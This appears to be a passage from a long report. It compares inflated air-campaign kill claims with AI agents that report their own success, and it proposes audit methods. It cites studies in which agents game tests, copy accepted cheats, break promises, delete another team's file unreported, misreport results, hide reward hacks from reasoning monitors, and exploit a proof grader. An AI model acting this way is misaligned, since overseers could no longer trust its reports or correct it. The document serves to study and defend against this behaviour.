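The share of red balls is both the software's estimate of the red area's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there next. In the model, the officer finds crime at the true rate wherever he goes, so no single observation is biased.

The estimates still go wrong. If the areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every split between the areas is equally likely. If the crime rates differ at all, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, the correct split would be about 48 to 52, but the urn ends at 0 to 100.

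The number of crimes found in an area depends on the crime rate multiplied by the number of visits. In a simplified example with trucks, patrols have a 10 percent chance of finding a truck on one road and an 11 percent chance on another, and planners divide each month's patrols in proportion to the previous month's finds. If they start with an even split, the second road gets 52.4 percent of the patrols the next month and 54.8 percent the month after, because each round multiplies the ratio of its patrols to the first road's by 1.1. The second road gets more than 90 percent after 25 rounds and 99 percent after 50.

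Crimes that residents report can limit the feedback loop because they enter the record no matter where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues tested this using estimates of drug crime in two areas of Oakland, one of which should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols. When the simulation used only crimes that officers discovered, it sent nearly all the patrols to that area. If discovered and reported crimes have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the area about 60 percent, which is still too high.

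They correct for this by discarding some of the discovered crimes. Suppose 900 patrols go to one area and 100 to another, and both areas have a 10 percent crime rate. Officers will find 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. The software discards 90 percent of the reports from the first area and 10 percent from the second, which leaves 9 from each. In simulations, this brought the estimates close to the true rates. It also worked on PredPol, a commercial policing program, although the predictions remained noisy.

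Dividing finds by patrols would correct the same example, because it gives 10 percent in both areas. Neither method helps with an area that nobody visits, so some patrols have to cover every area regardless of the record. The correction also depends on officers finding, and residents reporting, crime at its true rate, but according to the paper, real crime reports are skewed.

A fair objection to applying this to an air campaign is that police are supposed to cover each area in proportion to its crime, while a commander who only wants to destroy trucks could sensibly send every aircraft to the busier road. But he would then have no way to tell how much traffic the other road carried, and drivers would have a good reason to use it.

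### What changed in Commando Hunt V

Claims of destroyed and damaged trucks doubled between the dry seasons of 1969–70 and 1970–71, the third and fifth Commando Hunt campaigns. CHECO (2020), a study from the Air Force's wartime history program that has since been released, breaks the claims down by aircraft type. The table gives the largest contributors.

| Aircraft | Sorties against trucks, 1969–70 | Sorties against trucks, 1970–71 | Claims per sortie, 1969–70 | Claims per sortie, 1970–71 |
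|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-130 gunship | 703 | 1,311 | 4.81 | 9.72 |
| AC-119K gunship | 435 | 558 | 2.27 | 4.30 |
| B-57G bomber | – | 840 | – | 2.30 |
| F-4 fighter | 6,310 | 6,708 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| All aircraft | 15,777 | 14,152 | 0.62 | 1.48 |

The mix of aircraft changed a great deal, since gunships flew more of the sorties and the B-57G was new. If every type with a 1969–70 rate of claims per sortie had kept that rate, the total would have been about 12,900 trucks, counting the other types' actual claims. The changed mix explains about 3,000 of the 11,000 additional trucks claimed. The other 8,000 came from more claims per sortie, and AC-130s accounted for about 6,400 of those.

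Part of the increase came from the AC-130 crews' unofficial rule, which counted a direct 40-millimeter hit as a kill. When Seventh Air Force rescored the season under the stricter rule of May 1971, the combined total fell by about 2,000, to nearly 19,000. The AC-130s' rate fell from 9.7 to 8.2 trucks per sortie, still 70 percent higher than the year before. The AC-119K, which had lighter guns, improved by about 90 percent without the unofficial rule.

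Something else must have raised the gunships' claims. Traffic alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because the estimated tonnage entering Laos grew only from just under 64,000 tons to about 68,000. Better equipment is a plausible reason, since only one AC-130 had carried 40-millimeter guns the season before. But looser counting across gunship crews would have raised the figures in the same way. Seventh Air Force also rescored only the later season, so nobody can compare the two seasons under one rule.

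The sensors' count of trucks that entered Laos and did not return complicates the case for drift. It was an outside measure of a sort, and it rose about as fast as the claims.

| | 1969–70 | 1970–71 |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks entering minus trucks returning, by sensor | At most 2,100 | About 4,500 |
| Trucks claimed destroyed or damaged, per truck not returning | At least 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Trucks claimed destroyed, per truck not returning | At least 3.0 | 3.6 |
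| Secondary explosions and fires per claimed truck | 2.2 | 0.8 |

By this measure, the combined count was about as inflated in the earlier season as in the later one. The clearest drift was in how much crews had to see before using the word "destroyed". The fall in explosions per claim and the diverging indicators that the CIA noticed in 1970 also suggest this drift.

But the sensor field had changed too. Nalty writes that until the fall of 1970, Task Force Alpha laid its sensor strings along individual roads, and drivers could often bypass them. For the new campaign, it grouped the strings into bands across neighboring roads and valleys. The new layout may have detected trucks that the old one would have missed, which would raise the sensor count and hide a real increase in overclaiming.

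The other causes are harder to establish. North Vietnam adapted by dispersing and camouflaging its storage areas and building bypasses, but the idea that this inflated the truck count is an inference. There were indications that crews had attacked derelict trucks, but CHECO points out that most of the attacks were on moving ones.

The idea that crews were under pressure is also mostly an inference. One commander had complained of such pressure on forward air controllers, but Seventh Air Force judged the gunship crews honest. Lieutenant Colonel Vaughn Gallacher, who served in an air control center, later called the totals "impossible to prove." General Momyer said that claims had at times been twice the enemy's whole truck inventory. Both men had reason to doubt the totals, but neither remark explains why crews would have inflated them.

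There is better evidence that planners followed earlier results. Forward air controllers "probed" suspected storage areas with air strikes. When a strike produced explosions, they sent more until the results declined. Nineteen areas received less than 10 percent of the sorties against such targets and produced 83 percent of the reported secondary explosions. Task Force Alpha also predicted traffic from recent truck activity, and that season Seventh Air Force gave those predictions more weight when scheduling strikes.

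Unlike the urn, probing limited itself, because controllers moved on when the explosions stopped. It was a reasonable way to find hidden supplies, but the average result from the areas it found is weak evidence about the trail as a whole. In the following rainy season, Task Force Alpha let strings go silent if they were reporting less and less traffic, and the number of strings fell from 113 to 60. This saved sensors, and the remaining strings could still warn of a general increase, but traffic that returned to an abandoned stretch would not appear in the data.

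### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Several of these causes become more likely once people use a number to direct or reward work. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the rule from Goodhart through a rewording by Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it. The familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

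The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related argument about social statistics in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a number for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. If a headquarters rewards truck kills, Goodhart's law predicts that claims will become a poorer guide to trucks destroyed. Crews may also pass up a bulldozer or a fuel pump because it does not count as a truck, which is the kind of distortion Campbell described.

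Neither is a law in the strict sense, and a target does not always ruin a measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed mathematically that the effect of targeting a measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large. In what they call the weak form, pushing the measure further does not advance the goal, and in the strong form it does harm. For example, a headquarters that promotes the crew with the most claims will probably pick a good crew if every crew is off by only a few trucks. But if a few crews occasionally overclaim by hundreds, it will probably pick one of those.

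In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines each one, and the table applies these definitions to an air campaign.

| Mechanism | How the measure fails | Example from a strike system |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure and the goal differ somewhat, so picking the highest scores also picks large errors | If counting errors cause half the variation between crews, a crew with 20 more claims than average has destroyed only about 10 more trucks |
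| Extremal | The usual relation between the two breaks down at extreme values | An observer can count three secondary explosions, but has to guess when planners send him to a depot where hundreds go off |
| Causal | The two normally rise together, but raising the measure does not advance the goal | More delayed-action bombs produce more late explosions without burning more cargo |
| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the measure | Road crews put burned trucks back on the road for aircraft to attack again |

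An analyst can often correct a regressional error by discounting high scores, and *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest of the four to overcome. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because the relation between the measure and the goal may hold in every test and then change sharply once people push the measure further. Reward hacking by AI agents can involve the same mechanisms. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to maximize test coverage and writes tests that run the code without checking its logic.

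A measure can also drift without any of these pressures. The AC-130 crews may have adopted their rule simply because they believed the estimate that a hit from the new shell would destroy a truck.

### The body count in Vietnam

The ground war in Vietnam had no steadily moving front line, so American commanders used the number of enemy dead as a main measure of progress. They hoped to kill soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. In 1977 Douglas Kinnard, a retired Army general, published a survey of generals who had held command in Vietnam. Most of those who answered said that units often inflated the body count. We can't tell from their opinions how large the inflation was, and some may have wanted to blame the reporting system after a lost war. But their answers are more credible because they were criticizing reports from an army they had helped to lead.

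A body count also means little without an estimate of the enemy's strength, since 100,000 dead would be a third of a force of 300,000 but a fifth of a force of 500,000. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* (2015) describes how pressure affected that estimate in 1967. CIA analysts put total Communist strength in South Vietnam at 500,000 to 600,000, but the American command in Saigon would not go above about 300,000. The officer in charge of the command's estimates reportedly told a CIA counterpart that he agreed with the 500,000 figure but had to stay within the command's limit.

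In meetings that September, the military refused any number higher than 298,000. The final estimate, which left out irregular forces, was 208,000. Two of the command's intelligence officers later testified in a libel case that the limit had been political. Senior commanders feared that a higher number would reach the press and weaken support for the war. The sign of drift in the data was that the estimate stayed just below a fixed limit no matter how much evidence arrived.

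Even so, the CIA's figure may not have been right. The forces that attacked during the Tet offensive of early 1968 seemed smaller than the figure implied. The captured documents behind it may also have contained recruitment figures that local Viet Cong officials inflated to satisfy their superiors. Evidence that pressure shaped one estimate is a reason to distrust that estimate, but it doesn't show that the rival estimate is correct.

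### Ukraine's points for confirmed strikes

Ukraine has tied rewards to a strike count more directly. Its government gives military units points for strikes they confirm with video, and the units can exchange the points for drones and other equipment. Someone outside the unit can check the video, so it is much better evidence than a patrol's own body count.

UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sets New Record With Over 51,000 Verified Strikes Against Russian Troops* reports that Ukrainian forces recorded more than 51,000 verified strikes on Russian troops in November 2026, up 23 percent from October. The outlet, which is backed by the Ukrainian government, presents the total as a record for Russian personnel losses. But a verified strike is not necessarily a death or a separate casualty, since two drones can hit the same soldier and a wounded soldier may return to duty.

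The increase could be entirely real, if Ukraine flew more drones or Russia sent more men forward. It could also come from more units submitting video, or from reviewers accepting less convincing footage. To separate these explanations, an auditor would need the number of videos submitted, the share rejected, and the number of drones flown. Death notices in Russia could be an outside measure, although they appear late and miss some of the dead.

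The reward creates risks that video alone does not remove. A unit has a reason to film a second hit on a vehicle that is already disabled, so reviewers have to compare locations and times across units. It also has less reason to do useful work that earns no points, as Campbell's law predicts. If officials raise the points for one type of target, a later rise in strikes on it may reflect the higher reward. Raising the points is a legitimate way to direct units toward the most important targets, but it makes the monthly totals harder to compare.

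Adding different kinds of targets together causes a similar problem. Ukraine's drone branch reported hitting 2,379 targets in one day, including 379 drones, 51 drone launch sites and two aircraft or helicopters (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Unmanned Systems Forces Hit 2,379 Russian Targets in One Day*). If crews brought down 300 more drones the next day and hit the same number of everything else, the total would rise by 13 percent, even though Russia lost no more soldiers, guns or aircraft than the day before.

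### The drift audit

The audit starts before the season, when headquarters fixes in writing what counts as destroyed, damaged and unknown, with a few recorded examples of each. If a new weapon or new evidence makes the rule wrong, assessors can adopt a better one, but they should score every strike under both rules until the season ends. Headquarters should treat the outside measure the same way. If Task Force Alpha had kept some of its old sensor strings working beside the new bands, analysts could have estimated how much of the rise in sensor counts came from the change in layout.

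Next, the auditor rescores old cases under the new rule, including those from the season before the change. This requires the crews' original observations. The auditor can also keep a set of old recordings whose true results are known and mix them, unlabeled, with each season's new ones. If assessors counted 30 percent of the known misses as kills last year and count 40 percent of the same misses now, their standard has loosened. The set has to be fairly large, because with different samples of 100 misses each year, a rise from 30 to 40 percent could easily be due to chance, but with 400 each year that would be unlikely.

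The auditor then tracks the ratio of claims to an outside measure. In the example at the start, suppose photographs reveal one in five of the trucks that strikes destroy, and show 20 wrecks in the first season and 10 in the second. Claims per wreck rise from 18 to 42.5, a clear warning even though claims have grown by only 18 percent. Counts this small can vary by chance, so the auditor should combine several months or photograph more sites. The enemy may also have started removing wrecks faster. A second measure with different weaknesses, such as truck imports, can help the auditor tell whether claims have become less accurate or photographs now reveal a smaller share of the destroyed trucks.

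Every change also goes into a log. An entry should give these details:

- the old rule and the new one, in full
- the date it took effect, and in which units
- who approved it, and on what evidence
- the estimated effect on the count, from scoring the same strikes under both rules
- any change at about the same time in weapons, sensors, targets or rewards

An entry for the AC-130s' rule, written in late 1970, would have shown that the rule was based on an estimate. A reviewer could then have asked for a firing test at the start of the season, before the crews had claimed more than 10,000 trucks destroyed.

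## Auditing AI agents that report their own success

An AI coding agent can do a job, summarize it and run the tests that decide whether it counts as done. Developers use those results to train the agent further, and customers use them to decide how much work to give it. Aircrews over the Ho Chi Minh Trail similarly reported their own kills, and planners sent more aircraft where crews had reported success. If the comparison holds, an agent's reported success can rise while its work gets no better.

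### How far the comparison with Igloo White holds

The comparison assumes that an agent does the work and produces the record of it, and that people use that record to train the agent or decide whether to trust it. Agents clearly do the work, but they often control only part of the record. The software around an agent can log every command it runs and every file it changes. An auditor can also rerun the finished code on a clean machine, whereas nobody could repeat an attack on a convoy to check the first crew's claim.

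Rerunning works best when a task has a definite result, such as a program that no longer crashes. It helps less with a research summary, which someone has to judge, or with an email that has already reached a customer. In these cases, the agent's own account may be the main evidence, as the crews' reports were.

Training can make an AI agent's reports misleading, a problem the seismic sensors didn't have because they could not adjust their signals to suit an analyst. In reinforcement learning, a grader (usually a program) scores an agent's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If misleading summaries score better than honest ones, the agent will produce more of them, even if no one intended it.

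Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, worked with OpenAI to measure this tendency. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (2026) describes the experiment in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”*. The researchers took two copies of OpenAI's o3 model from late in its training and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the grader rewarded finished tasks, even if the agent had to lie. The other set stated the reverse. The researchers then had each copy promise a supervisor not to edit a file that its task required it to edit.

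The copy whose grader rewarded finished tasks broke its promise in 87 percent of cases, and the other copy did so in 9 percent. Each mostly did what its grader rewarded, against the leaders' stated wishes. The result comes from one older model, but it is direct evidence that training can produce an agent whose honesty depends on how it expects to be scored.

### From a request to a score

Suppose a customer complains that an online shop charged twice for an order, and a developer passes the complaint to an agent. The agent reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and writes a summary. A grader or a person then accepts or rejects the work. The table shows how each step can introduce a false success.

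| Step | How the agent can appear to succeed | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | It hides the second charge on the receipt but still bills the customer | Whether the bank records show one charge |
| Code | It writes code that recognizes the test order and returns the expected total | Results for orders the agent has never seen |
| Tests | It deletes a failing test or adds tests that check nothing | The original tests, from a copy the agent can't change |
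| Summary | It reports that all tests passed after running two of them | The log of commands |
| Score | The tests miss the fault, or the grader relies on the summary | A sample of accepted work, judged by someone who doesn't know the score |
| Next job | Later agents copy the accepted work | Whether work accepted earlier has failed since |

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing the task the measure stands for. Most of the middle column fits that definition, but an agent can also report a false success by mistake, for example after misreading the complaint. The customer is billed twice either way, so an auditor should count every false success first and look into the causes afterward.

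### How often agents cheat

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the scoring code. Rates of reward hacking ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated much more than DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without the same reinforcement learning, which supports the idea that training on scores encourages reward hacking.

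Newer models differ even more. The security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It runs each model through 25 scenarios, five times each, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

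A rate of 0.8 percent is about one run in 125. With so few runs, the true rate could be as high as 4 percent. The test therefore doesn't clearly separate GPT-6.2 Astra from the two Claude models, though it does separate all three from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent's run would count as a success if measured by free space.

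The choice of scenarios matters as much as the choice of model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average cheating rates of about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark, although the two models were level in Gray Swan's results. In one scenario, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but the rate fell to 7 percent after peralice added a line to the instructions saying that this was a benchmark of agent behavior. The results came from a few days' work, and peralice calls them tentative. Still, real jobs don't come with such a label, so the 34 percent is probably the better guide to how the model would behave in similar work.

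The model also misreported its work. Its summaries gave numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the differences changed what the solution did. An auditor who read only the summaries would have had no reason to object.

Some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played chess as a test of its ability. The model used a chess program in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the program in its final report. Hoang pointed out that a model trained to use tools could reasonably treat them as part of its ability. When the instructions defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it did not use the program in any of five games.

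Five games is a small sample, but a drop from 20 out of 20 to none is too large to be chance. Hoang's argument is a good reason not to call every use of the program cheating, but it doesn't justify failing to disclose that use, since anyone reading a report of 19 wins would want to know what chose the moves.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent got a programming problem with one deliberately wrong test that every correct solution would fail, so an agent that passed it had almost certainly cheated. The instructions forbade special treatment of test cases and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not do the task. Vaid tested 20,111 agents, most running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

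Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

When the team's shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted," 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work. Adding a line to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of them also cheated.

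Agents may take an accepted cheat as a sign that cheating is allowed. The cheat also shows them working code, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats. Correcting a cheat's label removes the apparent permission but leaves the code visible, so the two explanations call for different remedies. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

The timing of warnings also mattered. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat about a cheat with no label, 20 percent of agents still cheated, compared with 82 percent when the cheat had been accepted. A headquarters that counts a doubtful claim and investigates it months later faces a similar difficulty, because other crews may have adopted the practice by then.

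Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the wrong test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent received only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, it cheated on a new problem 39 percent of the time, hardly more than the usual 32 percent. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a wrong test, so the rates can't be applied to ordinary office work.

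Problems like these let an auditor measure how often a failure counts as a success, which is *m* in the correction formula for inflated counts. Nobody measured this rate for Commando Bolt. Suppose an agent passes 80 percent of its tasks, including every task it really completes. If *m* is 7 percent, the rate for agents working alone, it completed about 78 percent. If *m* is 44 percent, the rate for single agents who received the sentence about acceptance, it completed about 64 percent. Most real tests are harder to fake than Vaid's, so the correction would usually be smaller. But one sentence raised *m* sixfold, so an auditor has to measure it under the same instructions that the agents receive at work.

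### The Gemini 4 Argon case

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and auditors can search it for signs of cheating. Training can make those signs less reliable. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analyzed an existing small run that had done this. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

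An auditor who tracked only those terms would have reported a large improvement. But solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The next table converts these figures into counts, starting from 1,000 hacks and assuming that hacks increased by the same 26 percent.

| | Start of training | End of training |
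|---|---|---|
| Reward hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Frequency of hacking terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Hacking terms per hack (start = 100) | 100 | 31 |

On this assumption, the number of unmentioned hacks quadrupled. The last row shows the drift, with vocabulary traces per hack falling by more than two thirds. The number of hacks mentioned at all in the reasoning fell by only about 10 percent, so the model was probably also using fewer such terms in each of those.

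Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the mentions stayed roughly constant there. This is good evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't show how often Gemini 4 Argon itself hides shortcuts.

Vaid recounts that when Baker and colleagues (2025) added a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training reward, agents under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. Models can also leave shortcuts out of their reasoning without such pressure. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes models that learned to exploit a faulty grader more than 99 percent of the time but, in most of the test settings, mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

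An agent's mention of cheating is therefore useful evidence, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the agent was honest. The auditor needs to find cheats in the code itself and track what share of them the agent mentions in its reasoning, much as an Air Force analyst could have tracked the number of claims per photographed wreck.

### Benchmarks with faulty tests

Tests can be at fault as well as agents. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of coding agents. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. An agent sees the report and the code, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed."

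*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or about 82 problems. Many tests were too strict. One required a function with a particular name that the problem description never gave, so a correct fix under any other name failed. These flaws made agents look worse than they were. The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit the ones its model often failed.

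Another fault made agents look better than they were. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, so those problems must have been in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a setting that the description left out, and the model's reasoning included information about the setting from the project's release notes.

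Thirty-one problems are about 6 percent of the benchmark. The best score had risen 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. Remembered answers could in principle account for a gain that large, although earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of the problems were broken. An AI-assisted review had found 200 broken problems, and human engineers had found 249.

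A pass rate of 80.3 percent means 587 passes. If 200 problems were broken, the other 531 were sound, so at least 56 passes were on broken problems. The engineers' count of broken problems raises that minimum to 105. Some of those fixes may have been good, but the benchmark couldn't show it. Most of the rise from 23.3 percent is still likely real, because there are too few broken problems to explain it.

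Benchmark designers can look for such faults before agents exploit them. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted past failures into eight recurring patterns and turned them into a checklist. They also built BenchJack, a system that red-teams benchmarks by having coding agents search for ways to score without doing the task.

### Maintainers' verdicts and developers' estimates

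A change can pass sound tests and still not be good enough to use. Maintainers, the people who run a software project, also care whether a change is readable, fits the rest of the code and breaks nothing that the tests overlook. In a comparison published in March 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, maintainers of three projects from SWE-bench Verified reviewed AI-written fixes. They would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed the tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that their projects had adopted, and METR adjusted its estimate for this.

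Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built a benchmark around the same question. *FrontierCode 2.0*, from October 2026, grades a change on whether a maintainer would merge it into the project. In Anthropic's comparison the next month, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1 percent. That is well below the 80 percent scores on the older benchmarks, but the problems also differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much the older tests overstated performance.

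People who work with AI can misjudge the results as well. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers had expected a 24 percent reduction, and afterward they still thought AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

The slowdown applies only to the tools of early 2025. In February 2026 METR reported on a later experiment, in which developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 percent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR considered the new figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and left those tasks out of the experiment. AI may have helped most on those tasks, so the true gain was probably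 larger.

The first trial is still useful for the 39-point gap it found between the developers' estimate and the measured time. The developers had no obvious reason to overrate the tools, yet they were wrong about even the direction of the effect. A company that surveys its staff about time saved is also relying on self-reports, and needs to check them against some timed tasks.

### AI models as graders

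Few organizations can pay maintainers to read every change, so many have another AI model grade the work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2023 paper by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, tested this kind of grading on chatbot answers. GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did, and Anthropic's Claude v1 did the same by about 25 percent. The researchers thought they had too little data to be sure this was a bias.

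Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found firmer evidence of this bias in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They trained models to recognize their own summaries, and the better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own. All these models are obsolete, so a developer should measure the bias again for any grader now in use. One way is to have people and the grader score the same answers without being told which model wrote them, then check whether the grader scores its own model's answers higher than the people do. A grader built on the same model as the agent may also share the agent's mistakes.

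A reviewer can catch cheating by agents that run the same model as it does. In Vaid's experiment, such a reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also found an AI judge very effective at catching clear cases of reward hacking, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. In both studies, the reviewer could see the cheat in the code.

AI reviewers seem to do worse when they have to notice something missing. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers judged that 9.4 percent of the problems had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass as a success. The AI-assisted review found such tests in only 4.1 percent. The engineers looked only at the 286 problems that an automatic filter had flagged, so nobody knows how many faults the filter missed.

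Human reviewers can be too trusting. When AI graders marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice skimmed the runs, found the model's explanations believable and suspected a bug in the graders. A closer look at the code showed the graders were right. When a grader and an agent disagree, an auditor should therefore read the code first and the agent's explanation last.

### What a proof checker can establish

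Formal proof checking leaves much less to judgment. Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program at its core checks every step against fixed rules, so a persuasive explanation has no effect on the result. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem of his, because the proof was so intricate that he wasn't completely sure of it. Volunteers finished a Lean version in July 2022, which confirmed the theorem without anyone having to trust Scholze or the volunteers.

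The same check works on a proof from an AI agent, however the agent found it. But it establishes only that the proof is correct for the statement in the file, which may not be the statement people intended. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the file defines "prime" so loosely that every odd number counts. The statement is then trivial, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but it would not establish the intended claim about primes.

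Agents have exploited this gap. In a Google DeepMind experiment, a grader based on Lean decided which mathematical problems a group of AI agents had solved. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a way to make the grader accept proofs of statements other than the intended ones. The system stored accepted proofs automatically in a shared library, where other agents found the false ones and learned the trick.

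The group had solved 37 problems properly, according to the technology site tbreak. It then got the grader to accept false proofs for the other 34 in 27 minutes, which nearly doubled the official count to 71. About 24 percent of the agents objected, for example by auditing the false proofs and warning the others, but they could not remove a proof that the grader had accepted.

The sudden jump in pace, to less than a minute per problem, should have prompted a check of the statements. It is safer to keep each statement and its definitions in a file that agents can't change, and to have a mathematician read that file before the work starts. The grader then tests every proof against that file. Reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading a long proof, and the mathematician has to do it only once, however many proofs the agents submit.

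## Designing oversight that does not rest on self-reports

A locked file of mathematical statements works because the agents who submit proofs cannot change what they have to prove. Most work has no proof checker, but overseers can keep the same separation by having someone other than the operator choose which cases to check, hold the recordings and apply rules that everyone agreed on beforehand. The table lists ways to do this. Decoy trials and rescoring old cases under new rules belong in the same program.

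| Measure | What it catches | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | False claims in everyday work | Expert time for each case | Auditors can't recognize the errors |
| Machine labels that experts correct | A wrong total in a set too large for people to check | New expert labels for each version of the software | The experts' sample isn't random, or the experts are wrong |
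| Planted cases | Reviewers and auditors who miss errors | Building realistic cases that can't cause harm | People or models can tell them from real cases |
| Random withholding | Credit for results that would have happened anyway | The help that some people go without | The comparison group gets the help indirectly |
| Stopping rule set in advance | Managers who explain away bad results | Some needless stops | Nobody has the power to enforce it |
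| Separate custody of recordings | Edited or missing evidence | Secure storage and access | The custodian answers to the operator |

### Random audits

An auditor who finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. If the rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent. In general, an auditor who finds no errors in *n* cases can be equally confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 such cases.

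A random sample of 300 cases is nearly as informative about a million cases as about 10,000, so auditing a large system takes little more work than auditing a small one. At an hour per case, one person could finish in seven or eight weeks. Lugo and Davis point out that exhaustive testing is infeasible for AI software whose behavior varies with its inputs and operating conditions, so a sample is often the only option.

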